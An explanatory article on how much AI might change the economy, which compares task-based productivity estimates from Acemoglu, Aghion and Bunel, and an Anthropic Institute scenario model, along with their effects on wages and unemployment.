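# How Much Could AI Change the World in a Few Decades? The Range of Possible Futures

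## What the range of futures covers and how change is measured

Economists, AI developers, governments and research institutes have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world over the next few decades. The estimates are unusually far apart. At the low end is business as usual, in which output, health and daily life keep changing at roughly the pace of recent decades. At the high end is explosive growth, in which the economy grows by 20 to 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent norm. Writers who focus more on consequences than on growth rates describe transformative AI, which would affect society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or a compressed century, in which AI delivers many decades of scientific and medical progress within five to ten years.

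Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, use Daron Acemoglu and Dario Amodei to mark the ends of the range. Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, based on the share of tasks it affects and the cost it saves on each. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he estimates that total output would rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percent, also over ten years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. But he also said there is no scientific way to calculate whether the number is 5, 10 or 15, according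 to e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*.

We can compare the two claims using a household with an income of $80,000 (an invented figure), leaving inflation aside and assuming that its income rises exactly in step with the economy. At 2 percent growth a year, it would earn about $97,500 after ten years without AI. Acemoglu's estimate would add between $1,100 and $1,600 to that tenth year's income. Ten years of growth at 10 percent would instead bring the household to about $207,000, and at 15 percent to $324,000. The family might not notice the gain Acemoglu estimates, but the faster growth would give it an income that today belongs to a different social class, and everyone else's income would rise too.

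Other forecasters also disagree widely. Cunningham (2025), in *forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists two estimates from March 2025 that differ by a factor of about 100. Economists at the European Central Bank estimated that AI would add 0.29 percent to growth, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 30 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2021), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, surveyed the economic models behind such estimates and also found very different outcomes for output, wages and workers' share of income.

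### Output, productivity, levels and rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP excludes the effect of inflation, so a rise means more goods and services rather than higher prices.

Some of that rise comes from more people at work or more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it rises with better technology, methods and organisation. If output grows by 3 percent while the combined input of labour and capital grows by 2 percent, TFP accounts for the remaining 1 percent. Vox uses a coffee shop with five baristas to illustrate why economists care about TFP. The first espresso machine makes the baristas vastly more productive, but the 200th does nothing, because five people cannot run 200 machines. Adding equipment for a fixed workforce therefore eventually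 stops raising output, whereas a better way of making coffee goes on helping. Acemoglu gives separate figures for TFP and GDP because higher productivity makes extra investment worthwhile, and that investment lifts GDP by more than the gain in TFP alone.

A second distinction, between levels and growth rates, causes more confusion. A level is the size of the economy at some date, and a growth rate is how fast that size changes. Acemoglu's 1.1 to 1.6 percent is a change in the level, spread over a decade. In a report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026), the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in its most optimistic case, and 0.2 to 0.4 points if adoption is slow. The OECD's gain recurs every year, while Acemoglu's is the total for the decade. If hours worked don't change,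 ten years of an extra 1.3 points would leave output almost 14 percent higher than it would otherwise be. For the United States, whose GDP is about $32 trillion, the first year's gain alone would be about $416 billion. The OECD's optimistic case would also be a sharp break for the G7 economies, where labour productivity grew by only 0.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2023.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in the size of the economy. An economy that grows at rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting size. At 2 percent, output doubles in 35 years. At 4.7 percent it doubles in 15 years, and at 16.6 percent it grows tenfold in 15 years.

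| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas advise thinking about levels of output rather than growth rates, and the last column illustrates why better than the first. Most people have no intuition about whether 16.6 percent is a plausible growth rate, but they can at least begin to ask what an economy ten times the size of today's would make, and for whom. Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would already roughly double the economy. They contrast it with the 30 percent a year or more that Leopold Aschenbrenner contemplates in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and with advice from Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, to expect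 "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100 percent a year. Fifteen years of that would multiply output by 32,768, and that figure is probably a better test of the claim than any argument about the rate.

The level of output at the end of a period also doesn't show how growth was spread over it. Output could double in 15 years through steady growth of 4.7 percent a year, or through ten ordinary years at 2 percent followed by five at a little over 10 percent. In the second case, an observer in the tenth year would see no sign of AI in the growth figures, although output still doubles by year 15.

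### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, written to explore consequences without assigning a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or best estimate. Readers can easily confuse the two when they see a number quoted outside its original document.

Anthropic's economic model, for example, has three scenarios for US GDP in 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. At 2025 prices, GDP would be $34.1 trillion if AI matters about as much as the internet did, $36.3 trillion if it can do half of all knowledge work, and $44.4 trillion if it does nearly all such work by itself and keeps improving itself while businesses adopt it very fast. Without AI, GDP would be about $33.5 trillion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the largest figure at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and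 World Bank meetings in October 2026, and it made the headlines. That figure is the model's result if its conditions hold, not a prediction that they will. Someone who doubts it has to say which condition will fail, but accepting the model doesn't settle how likely the conditions are.

Elon Musk made a forecast in September 2026 when he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth the following year, from 2 percent to 4 percent (The Tribune, *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*). The national accounts for 2027 will show whether growth reached 4 percent, but they won't by themselves show that AI was the cause. Moll and Imas also make a forecast when they call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent is harder to classify, because he said that AI could bring it about but gave no odds.

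### What the long record of growth supports

For most of history the world economy hardly grew. Mint puts average growth over the 17 centuries before 1700 at 0.1 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 700 years. Growth rose to 0.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1820 and had reached 1.9 percent by the end of the 19th century. In the 20th century it averaged 2.8 percent, which doubled output every 25 years.

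Each camp cites a different fact about past growth, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) presents both. GDP per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while total world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, since the beginnings of farming. These facts do not conflict, because the first is about average income in the leading countries and the second is about the combined output of all people over a much longer period.

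Chad Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, shows the steady version in a set of slides. Income per person in the United States has risen by 2.0 percent a year since 1880. Electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived in that time, and none produced a lasting speed-up. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may be the latest one needed to keep it at 2 percent. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, warns that a wrong forecast can look reasonable. An economist at the end of the 1960s could have pointed to the coming internet, cheaper travel and better finance and predicted that growth would double, but it slumped after 1970.

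The case for acceleration draws on a longer history. Vox describes work by David Roodman, who traced world output back to 10,000 BCE and found superexponential growth, meaning that the growth rate rises over time. Roodman warns that the ancient data are poor, but the pattern fits a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. The loop stopped when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, which would explain why growth rates in the leading economies have been flat since. If AI systems and robots could do the work of additional people, including having ideas, and if factories could build them faster than parents raise children, the loop might start again.

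Sceptics answer that there is no precedent for a change this large. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's work, notes that growth has risen by about three percentage points in the past, but never by 30. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu replies that proportions matter more. Industrial societies grew far faster than agrarian ones, which in turn probably grew far faster than hunter-gatherers, so another jump of that order would fit the pattern. He also points to countries that have managed double-digit growth. Those countries were catching up, however, and could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, which the leading economies can't do.

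Growth has accelerated two or three times in 10,000 years, so 2 or 3 percent a year isn't a natural limit just because no living person has known anything else. But those accelerations are too few to predict the date or size of the next one, and the 150 years of steady growth come entirely from a period when people did all the research. Whether that period is a guide to the future depends on whether AI can take over the researchers' part of the loop, which we can't learn from growth statistics.

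### Capability, output and welfare

People who argue about how much AI will change the world are often arguing about different things. Some mean capability (what AI systems can do), some mean output (what the economy produces), and others mean welfare (how people live, including whether they are healthy, poor, or safe). Any of these can change without the others.

Moll and Imas illustrate the first gap. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they still expect single-digit growth because they think capabilities raise GDP only after long and variable lags. A paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, reported in Import AI, puts the AI sector of the US economy at about $250 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality improvements, the sector was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a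 year, and conventional GDP statistics show very little of this. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) observes that GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge sums spent on AI infrastructure at once, while understating the productivity gains that spread to other industries. Some uses of AI may produce no overall gain. Turner writes in *AI will not supercharge GDP* (2025) that if every marketing department adopts AI to win the same customers, consumers gain nothing and GDP does not rise.

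GDP can also grow while lives do not improve, because it measures total output and not who receives it. Mint, citing the historian Greg Clark, reports that an English construction worker in 1800 earned the same real wage as one in 1230 because a growing population had absorbed all the extra production. The $80,000 household example above assumes that incomes keep up with the economy, but these workers' wages failed to do so for nearly six centuries. A modern version would be caused by who owns capital rather than by population growth. Imas points out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, the effect on welfare can be very bad even as the economy grows.

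The opposite failure, a gain in welfare that GDP hardly registers, follows from how statisticians calculate real growth. As Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out for consumption, the growth rate is a weighted average:

g = Σ σᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is that good's share of total spending. A good that makes up 20 percent of spending adds 0.2 percent to the total when its quantity rises by 1 percent.

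Imas borrows the example of artificial light from the economist Luis Garicano. A household in 1800 gave up a day's pay to light its home, and by the 1990s light had become 40,000 times cheaper in real terms. People did not buy 40,000 times as much, because they only needed their rooms to be so bright, so the share of income they spent on light shrank to almost nothing. Its weight in measured growth shrank too, because that weight depends on its share of spending. If light takes 10 percent of spending, doubling its quantity adds ten percentage points to growth; at a tenth of a percent, the same doubling adds a tenth of a point. A family that can light its whole house without thinking about the cost lives quite differently from one that rations candles, yet lighting is now a tiny part of GDP. If AI made medical advice that cheap, people's lives would change in a similar way while medical advice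 shrank to a tiny part of GDP.

Trammell's main objection to GDP is that the weighted average tracks well-being reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same way at every income, but a billionaire spends a smaller share on food than someone who is starving. He considers the usual complaints about GDP less serious, because statisticians could in principle extend it to cover free goods, housework and health. He thinks GDP is still a good guide for comparing countries today or one country across decades, but a weak one for comparing possible futures with different technologies. If we could find out which of two futures had come about by 2046, he argues, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. He offers examples rather than a measured correlation, since nobody can list the possible paths of technology and weigh them, so "often" is a judgement.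 His argument is still a reason to be careful with the numbers at both ends of the range, which are nearly all about output.

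## How assumptions about tasks become estimates of output

Acemoglu's low estimate and the $44.4 trillion economy that Jack Clark cited both come from task models. A task model treats production as many separate tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses a nurse as its example. She checks on patients, draws blood, charts vital signs, plans care for the shift and orders supplies. AI might chart the vital signs by itself and help her plan the shift, but it can't bathe a patient. An economist with a task model makes similar judgements about all the work in the economy, estimating how much of it AI can do, how often people will use AI for it, and how much cheaper it then becomes.

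### Hulten's theorem

Economists add up these savings with a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the task's share of total spending times the percentage fall in its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract reviews account for $2 of every $100 an economy spends, that firms use AI for half of them, and that each of those reviews then costs 30 percent less. The economy saves 30 cents in every $100, so it can produce as much as before with 0.3 percent fewer resources, and TFP rises by about 0.3 percent.

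For many tasks, the gains add up:

TFP gain ≈ Σ ωᵢ dᵢ aᵢ

Here ωᵢ is task i's share of total spending, dᵢ is the fraction of its instances that involve AI, and aᵢ is the cost saving on each of those. An instance is a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. If we use averages instead of going through the tasks one by one, the sum becomes a product of four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ s × m × d × a

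In this version, m is the share of all paid work that AI affects, and s is labour's share of income. The formula includes s because m weights work by wages, and wages are only part of production costs. If AI cut the whole wage bill by 10 percent in an economy where labour receives 60 percent of income, total costs would fall by 6 percent.

With the theorem, economists don't have to work out how every task depends on every other, because what people pay for a task already reflects what a little more of it is worth to them. But the theorem is accurate only for small changes, and only in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. When a task becomes far cheaper, as artificial light did, its share of spending changes, so the old share is no longer the right weight.

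### Acemoglu's estimate and its successor

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated the four numbers for *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* using evidence that other researchers had mostly gathered in 2023. Each part of his result therefore reflects the evidence from a particular time.

He put the share of work exposed to AI at about 20 percent. The figure came from Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a job as exposed if a large language model could greatly reduce the time that some of its tasks take. Using AI for an exposed task doesn't always save money, so he also needed the share of exposed tasks for which it would. For that he used research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They found that US firms would save money by adopting AI in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could perform. Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of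 the economy's work, which MIT Sloan rounds to 5 percent.

The cost saving of 27 percent is the average of two results. Noy and Zhang had found that ChatGPT raised the productivity of office professionals by 40 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had measured a 14 percent gain among customer service workers who received suggested replies from an AI tool. The labour share, adjusted for the kind of work AI affects, was 53.5 percent according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The whole calculation is then

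0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years. The result is small mainly because so little work counts as both exposed and profitable. If AI did that 4.6 percent of work for nothing, a saving of 100 percent instead of 27, the same formula would still give only about 2.5 percent.

The 23 percent is the weakest of the four inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out in *AI and Growth* that holding it fixed for a decade means assuming that AI will not get any cheaper to use. It also applies to computer vision, while most of the excitement is about systems that write, program and converse. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object more generally that low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4 and ignore those of future ones. They advocate an economy that does not pursue growth,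 so they have no stake in a high estimate, and they are right about Acemoglu's inputs. But their objection does not affect the formula, and anyone who shares it can recalculate with different inputs.

Aghion and Bunel did this a few months after Acemoglu. For exposure they chose 60 percent, from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues of the abilities that jobs require. For profitability they returned to Svanberg and colleagues, who had also projected how the 23 percent would change as AI became cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years, and if costs fall by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent do. Aghion and Bunel took the slower decline. They raised the cost saving to 40 percent by including an experiment in which programmers became 55.8 percent more productive, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested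 too narrow a task, and by using the customer service workers' later gain of about 25 percent instead of their first month's 14. They kept the labour share at 57 percent, the value they attribute to Acemoglu. Their result is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

or 6.8 percent over ten years, which is about 0.68 percentage points a year and ten times Acemoglu's figure. Using the lowest and highest values they found for each input, they got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

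The exposure figure accounts for more of the gap than any other input. Aghion and Bunel would have arrived at 2.3 percent over the decade instead of 6.8 if they had used Acemoglu's 20 percent and kept their other values. Their 60 percent is also questionable, because it is a share of tasks and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. The 40 percent saving comes from experiments on programming, professional writing and customer chat, which researchers chose because AI seemed suited to them. The average saving across 30 percent of all work is probably lower than in these three kinds. But the experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, and later systems can do much more, so the two errors may partly cancel.

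Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, by supposing that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Electricity raised Europe's annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and digital technology raised America's by 0.8 percentage points from the mid-1990s. Both figures are above their task-based estimate but far below explosive growth. They expect the extra growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI for producing goods and services, because adoption raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

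### The Anthropic Institute model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) extended this kind of calculation to capital, wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. Anthropic develops and sells the Claude models, so it has an interest in how important investors and governments expect AI to be. The paper states that its authors' views are not necessarily the company's. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Readers can check the arithmetic because the equations and inputs are public. Bias would be more likely to enter through the choice of inputs, to which the paper assigns no probabilities.

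Five inputs describe what AI does to production:

- The affected tasks, m, are the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, weighted by wages.
- Adoption, d, is the fraction of those tasks' instances that people or firms actually carry out with AI.
- The gain per task, a, is the fall in the cost of each such instance, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.30 means 35 percent more work for the same cost, 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much.
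- The share automated is the fraction of AI-assisted instances in which AI does the job outright instead of helping a worker.
- New tasks are the amount of new human work that appears for each unit of work AI takes over.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with m at 0.14 and d at 0.10, so AI has a part in 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The value of m comes from records of how people use Claude at work, with assistance counting half as much as automation, while d is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. The values of m chosen for 2030 run from 0.2 to 0.5, spanning the range Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. The starting values for a, from 0.30 to 0.45, reflect trials and results at leading firms. An Anthropic analysis of Claude conversations had suggested a value of 1.6, or roughly a fivefold gain. The scenarios start at about a quarter of 1.6, and even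 the most extreme reaches only half of it by 2030.

The 2030 values, multiplied together and then by a labour share of 0.6, give the following TFP gains:

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.72 percent.
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or 3.24 percent.
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent.

The full model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The two sets of figures differ mainly because the short formula keeps each task's original share of spending. In the full model, that share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so further savings on it count for less. The full model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below one, tasks that AI doesn't improve hold output back. The difference between the two sets is negligible in the modest scenario and noticeable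 in the extreme one, as we would expect, because the short formula comes from a theorem about small changes.

The extreme product is 20 times the modest one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it on three times as large a fraction of them, and the gain per task is 2.7 times as large. Raising one input to its extreme value and keeping the other two modest gives a TFP gain of only 1.8 percent for m, 2.2 percent for d, or 1.9 percent for a. Two economists could therefore differ by a seemingly reasonable margin on each input and reach incompatible estimates for 2030.

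The inputs can vary separately. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but firms adopted it as slowly as in the modest one, the TFP gain would be 4.8 percent, which is a third of the gain in the extreme scenario but still more than in the substantial one.

The table compares the five calculations. Their definitions do not match exactly, because Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, asks whether AI would be profitable to use, while d is the fraction of instances in which people use it. The gains in those two calculations are also simple percentages, while Korinek and colleagues use logarithms.

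| Estimate | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Gain per task | Labour share | TFP gain from the formula | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.72% | 6 years |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% | 6 years |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% | 6 years |

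The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate in every column except the last. Aghion and Bunel assume AI is involved in 30 percent of the economy's work, the same share as in the extreme scenario, so their estimate differs from it mostly in the gain per task and the time allowed. The MIT Stone Center converts the full model's results into annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 is a little above the substantial scenario.

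In the technical paper's extreme scenario, AI can do about 80 percent of cognitive work by 2030 and is doing a little under half of it, though short descriptions of the scenario can make it sound as if AI does nearly all of it. AI does nine-tenths of its share without a worker. The rest of the economy's labour, such as construction and cleaning, goes on as before. In this model, growth of 15 percent a year is therefore possible without AI doing everything, but AI's share of the economy's work has to rise from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years.

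### From productivity to GDP

A 13.4 percent gain in TFP becomes a 32.4 percent gain in GDP because firms add capital. When AI takes over a task, the employer stops paying a wage for it and starts paying for servers, software and the buildings that house them. This raises demand for capital and the return its owners earn, so people build more of it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent capital earns.

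In the modest scenario, the capital stock ends up 2.3 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Because capital receives 40 percent of income, this raises output by about 0.9 percent, and the 0.7 percent gain in TFP brings the total increase to 1.6 percent. In the substantial scenario, TFP adds about 3 percentage points to output and a 13.8 percent larger capital stock adds between 5 and 6, but higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, leaving an increase of 8.3 percent. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger and adds more to output than the TFP gain does, but mass unemployment subtracts several points.

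| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
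| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Nobody has measured how quickly the economy could add this capital, and the GDP estimate depends heavily on it. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI. If investors supplied any amount at the old return, it would be 43 percent higher. The paper acknowledges that it assumes a larger response than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. Its justification is that much of the capital would be computing equipment, which firms finance in a world market and can build in a year or two. That is reasonable if electricity, chips and building permits are available on the same schedule.

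The growth rates in the table describe only the last year before 2030, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The model gives no reason to expect growth to stay at 15.4 percent, a rate that would double the economy every four and a half years. Part of that growth comes from AI spreading into work where nobody used it before, which can happen only once.

### Who receives the gains

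Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, and includes 62 percent of US workers and all the work that AI affects. Everyone else works in jobs such as construction, cleaning, transport and repair. The split is coarse, since the cognitive group includes healthcare practitioners, and therefore registered nurses, even though Anthropic's web page names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move to.

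Suppose an office manager and an electrician would each earn $80,000 in 2030 without AI (again an invented figure), and each gets the average change for their group. In the modest scenario, the manager gains about $300 and the electrician about $900. In the substantial scenario, the manager loses about $200 and the electrician gains $4,700. In the extreme scenario, the manager earns $70,800, if he still has a job, and the electrician earns nearly $107,000. Her pay rises even though her work hasn't changed, because people in a richer economy buy more wiring work, AI can't do any of it, and few of the laid-off managers can retrain quickly enough to compete with her.

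The TFP formula counts only the cost saving, regardless of whether AI helps workers or replaces them. A lawyer who drafts contracts 57 percent faster with AI and an AI system that drafts them alone for the same saving add equally to productivity. The difference is large for wages, because workers lose the whole wage for an automated task, however little the employer saves. The scenarios therefore also vary the share automated, which rises from 50 percent in the modest scenario to 75 and then 90 percent, and the number of new tasks, which falls from one for every two that AI automates to one for every four and then to none.

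In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by a quarter while total income rises by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Owners of capital receive the entire gain, which raises their income by 81 percent. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 percent, and other workers' total pay rises by nearly the same amount of money. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

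That would at least leave a large surplus to share. They also ran a less favourable combination. It pairs the substantial scenario's capability and adoption with the extreme scenario's automation, slow job changes and lack of new tasks, and assumes that the capital stock responds weakly to higher returns. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher than without AI, close enough to the ordinary substantial scenario that GDP alone would hardly distinguish the two economies. But most workers would notice the difference, because total labour income is lower than it would have been without AI, by 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the economy's gain.

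In theory, workers gain more from AI as capital has more time to adjust. In standard growth models, firms can eventually build as much capital as they want at the usual return, and the gains then go to wages. If capital adjusted that fully by 2030, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 30 percent higher than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. With the slowest capital response tested, wages would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI.

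The unemployment figures rest on less evidence than the output figures, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure how they fare. They depend partly on how fast cognitive workers' pay falls when demand for them drops, which affects the split between lower pay and lost jobs. The 17.9 percent unemployment rate in the table assumes that half of the necessary adjustment happens within a year. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted at once, cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment would reach 24 percent. The harm to cognitive workers is severe in both cases.

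The estimates also depend on how hard it is to change occupations. Judging by ordinary times, the authors estimate that an unemployed person's search outside their own occupational group is 17 percent as effective as a search within it. They use that value in the modest scenario but reduce it to 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one, arguing that managers and professionals cross over less often than sales and office workers, and that crossing gets harder when many people attempt it at once. This is plausible, but it means that some of the rise in unemployment from 4.6 to 11.9 percent comes from a harsher assumption about the job market rather than from more powerful AI.

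### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, and robotics does not advance rapidly. Capable robots would raise output above the figures in the table. They would also compete with the electrician, whose large raise depends on machines being unable to do her job. If robots improve quickly, then, the model probably overstates wages outside cognitive work.

Korinek and colleagues leave slumps in demand out of their model, which makes the picture too favourable. In a real economy, laid-off workers spend less, and the businesses they used to buy from may then lay off their own staff. Because the model excludes this, along with ordinary recessions and financial crises, unemployment in the extreme scenario could be too low even if every assumption about AI is right. Building data centres has the opposite effect, since it creates demand for workers and materials before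 AI saves anyone money. The model leaves this out too, so its early GDP figures are probably too low. Several reviewers wanted Anthropic to state this omission more clearly.

The three scenarios also leave out catastrophes caused by AI and, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes, political obstacles such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. These would generally reduce output, but not equally in every scenario. Dangerous systems and public hostility are greater risks in a world where AI does 30 percent of all work within four years than in one where it does 4 percent, so leaving them out probably overstates output most in the extreme scenario.

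The model omits some losses and gains to individuals. A laid-off manager who finds work as an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage in the model. In reality, people who change occupation after losing a job usually take a pay cut, so the model understates the cost of displacement. It also assigns no value to what AI does for people at home, which could improve their lives but which GDP mostly ignores. The small estimate of how much AI speeds up research is intended as a lower bound, and more than one reviewer argued that it is too low.

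Reviewers also disagreed about the scenarios. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink, since cheaper work can attract more customers. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show.

The model stops at the start of 2030, largely because the authors did not want to assume that robotics would make no progress for longer. This doesn't bias the figures for 2030, but it can mislead readers interested in the next few decades. Even in the modest scenario, adoption is unfinished by then, with AI taking part in only 4 percent of the economy's work. If people eventually used AI for all cognitive work, with no improvement in the gain per task, the same formula would give a TFP gain of about 11 percent (0.6 × 0.624 × 1 × 0.30). At the modest scenario's pace, that would take decades and add only a fraction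 of a percentage point to growth each year. But wider use alone would bring the total gain close to what the extreme scenario produces in six years.

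## Why capable AI may change the economy slowly

Many researchers think adoption is likely to be as slow as in the modest scenario, even if AI systems improve quickly. Organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new technology, and the tasks AI can't do limit the value of the tasks it can.

### Invention, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how earlier technologies spread. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. For a sense of scale, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) puts broadband's contribution to annual US growth in the late 1990s at about one percentage point.

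*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into useful products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through homes, firms and public services. Each process has its own speed. In slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, using software as his example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation comes when people reorganise around the new ability, which in this case might mean software so personalised that no two users have the same version.

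A method that does well in tests can still be far from a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Similarly, they argue that a model that passes the bar exam shows progress in methods, but that a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

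They predict that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because institutions and regulators there demand evidence that takes years to collect. They also expect much human work to become telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. In their September 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters, since their thesis doesn't depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model wouldn't refute the thesis, and rapid adoption in hospitals, courts and power stations would be much stronger evidence against it.

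### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that changed the economy slowly. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes its history. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. A factory at the time ran on one large steam engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and most of the shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use.

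The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. Owners could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, new procedures and workers with different skills, and an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to abandon it.

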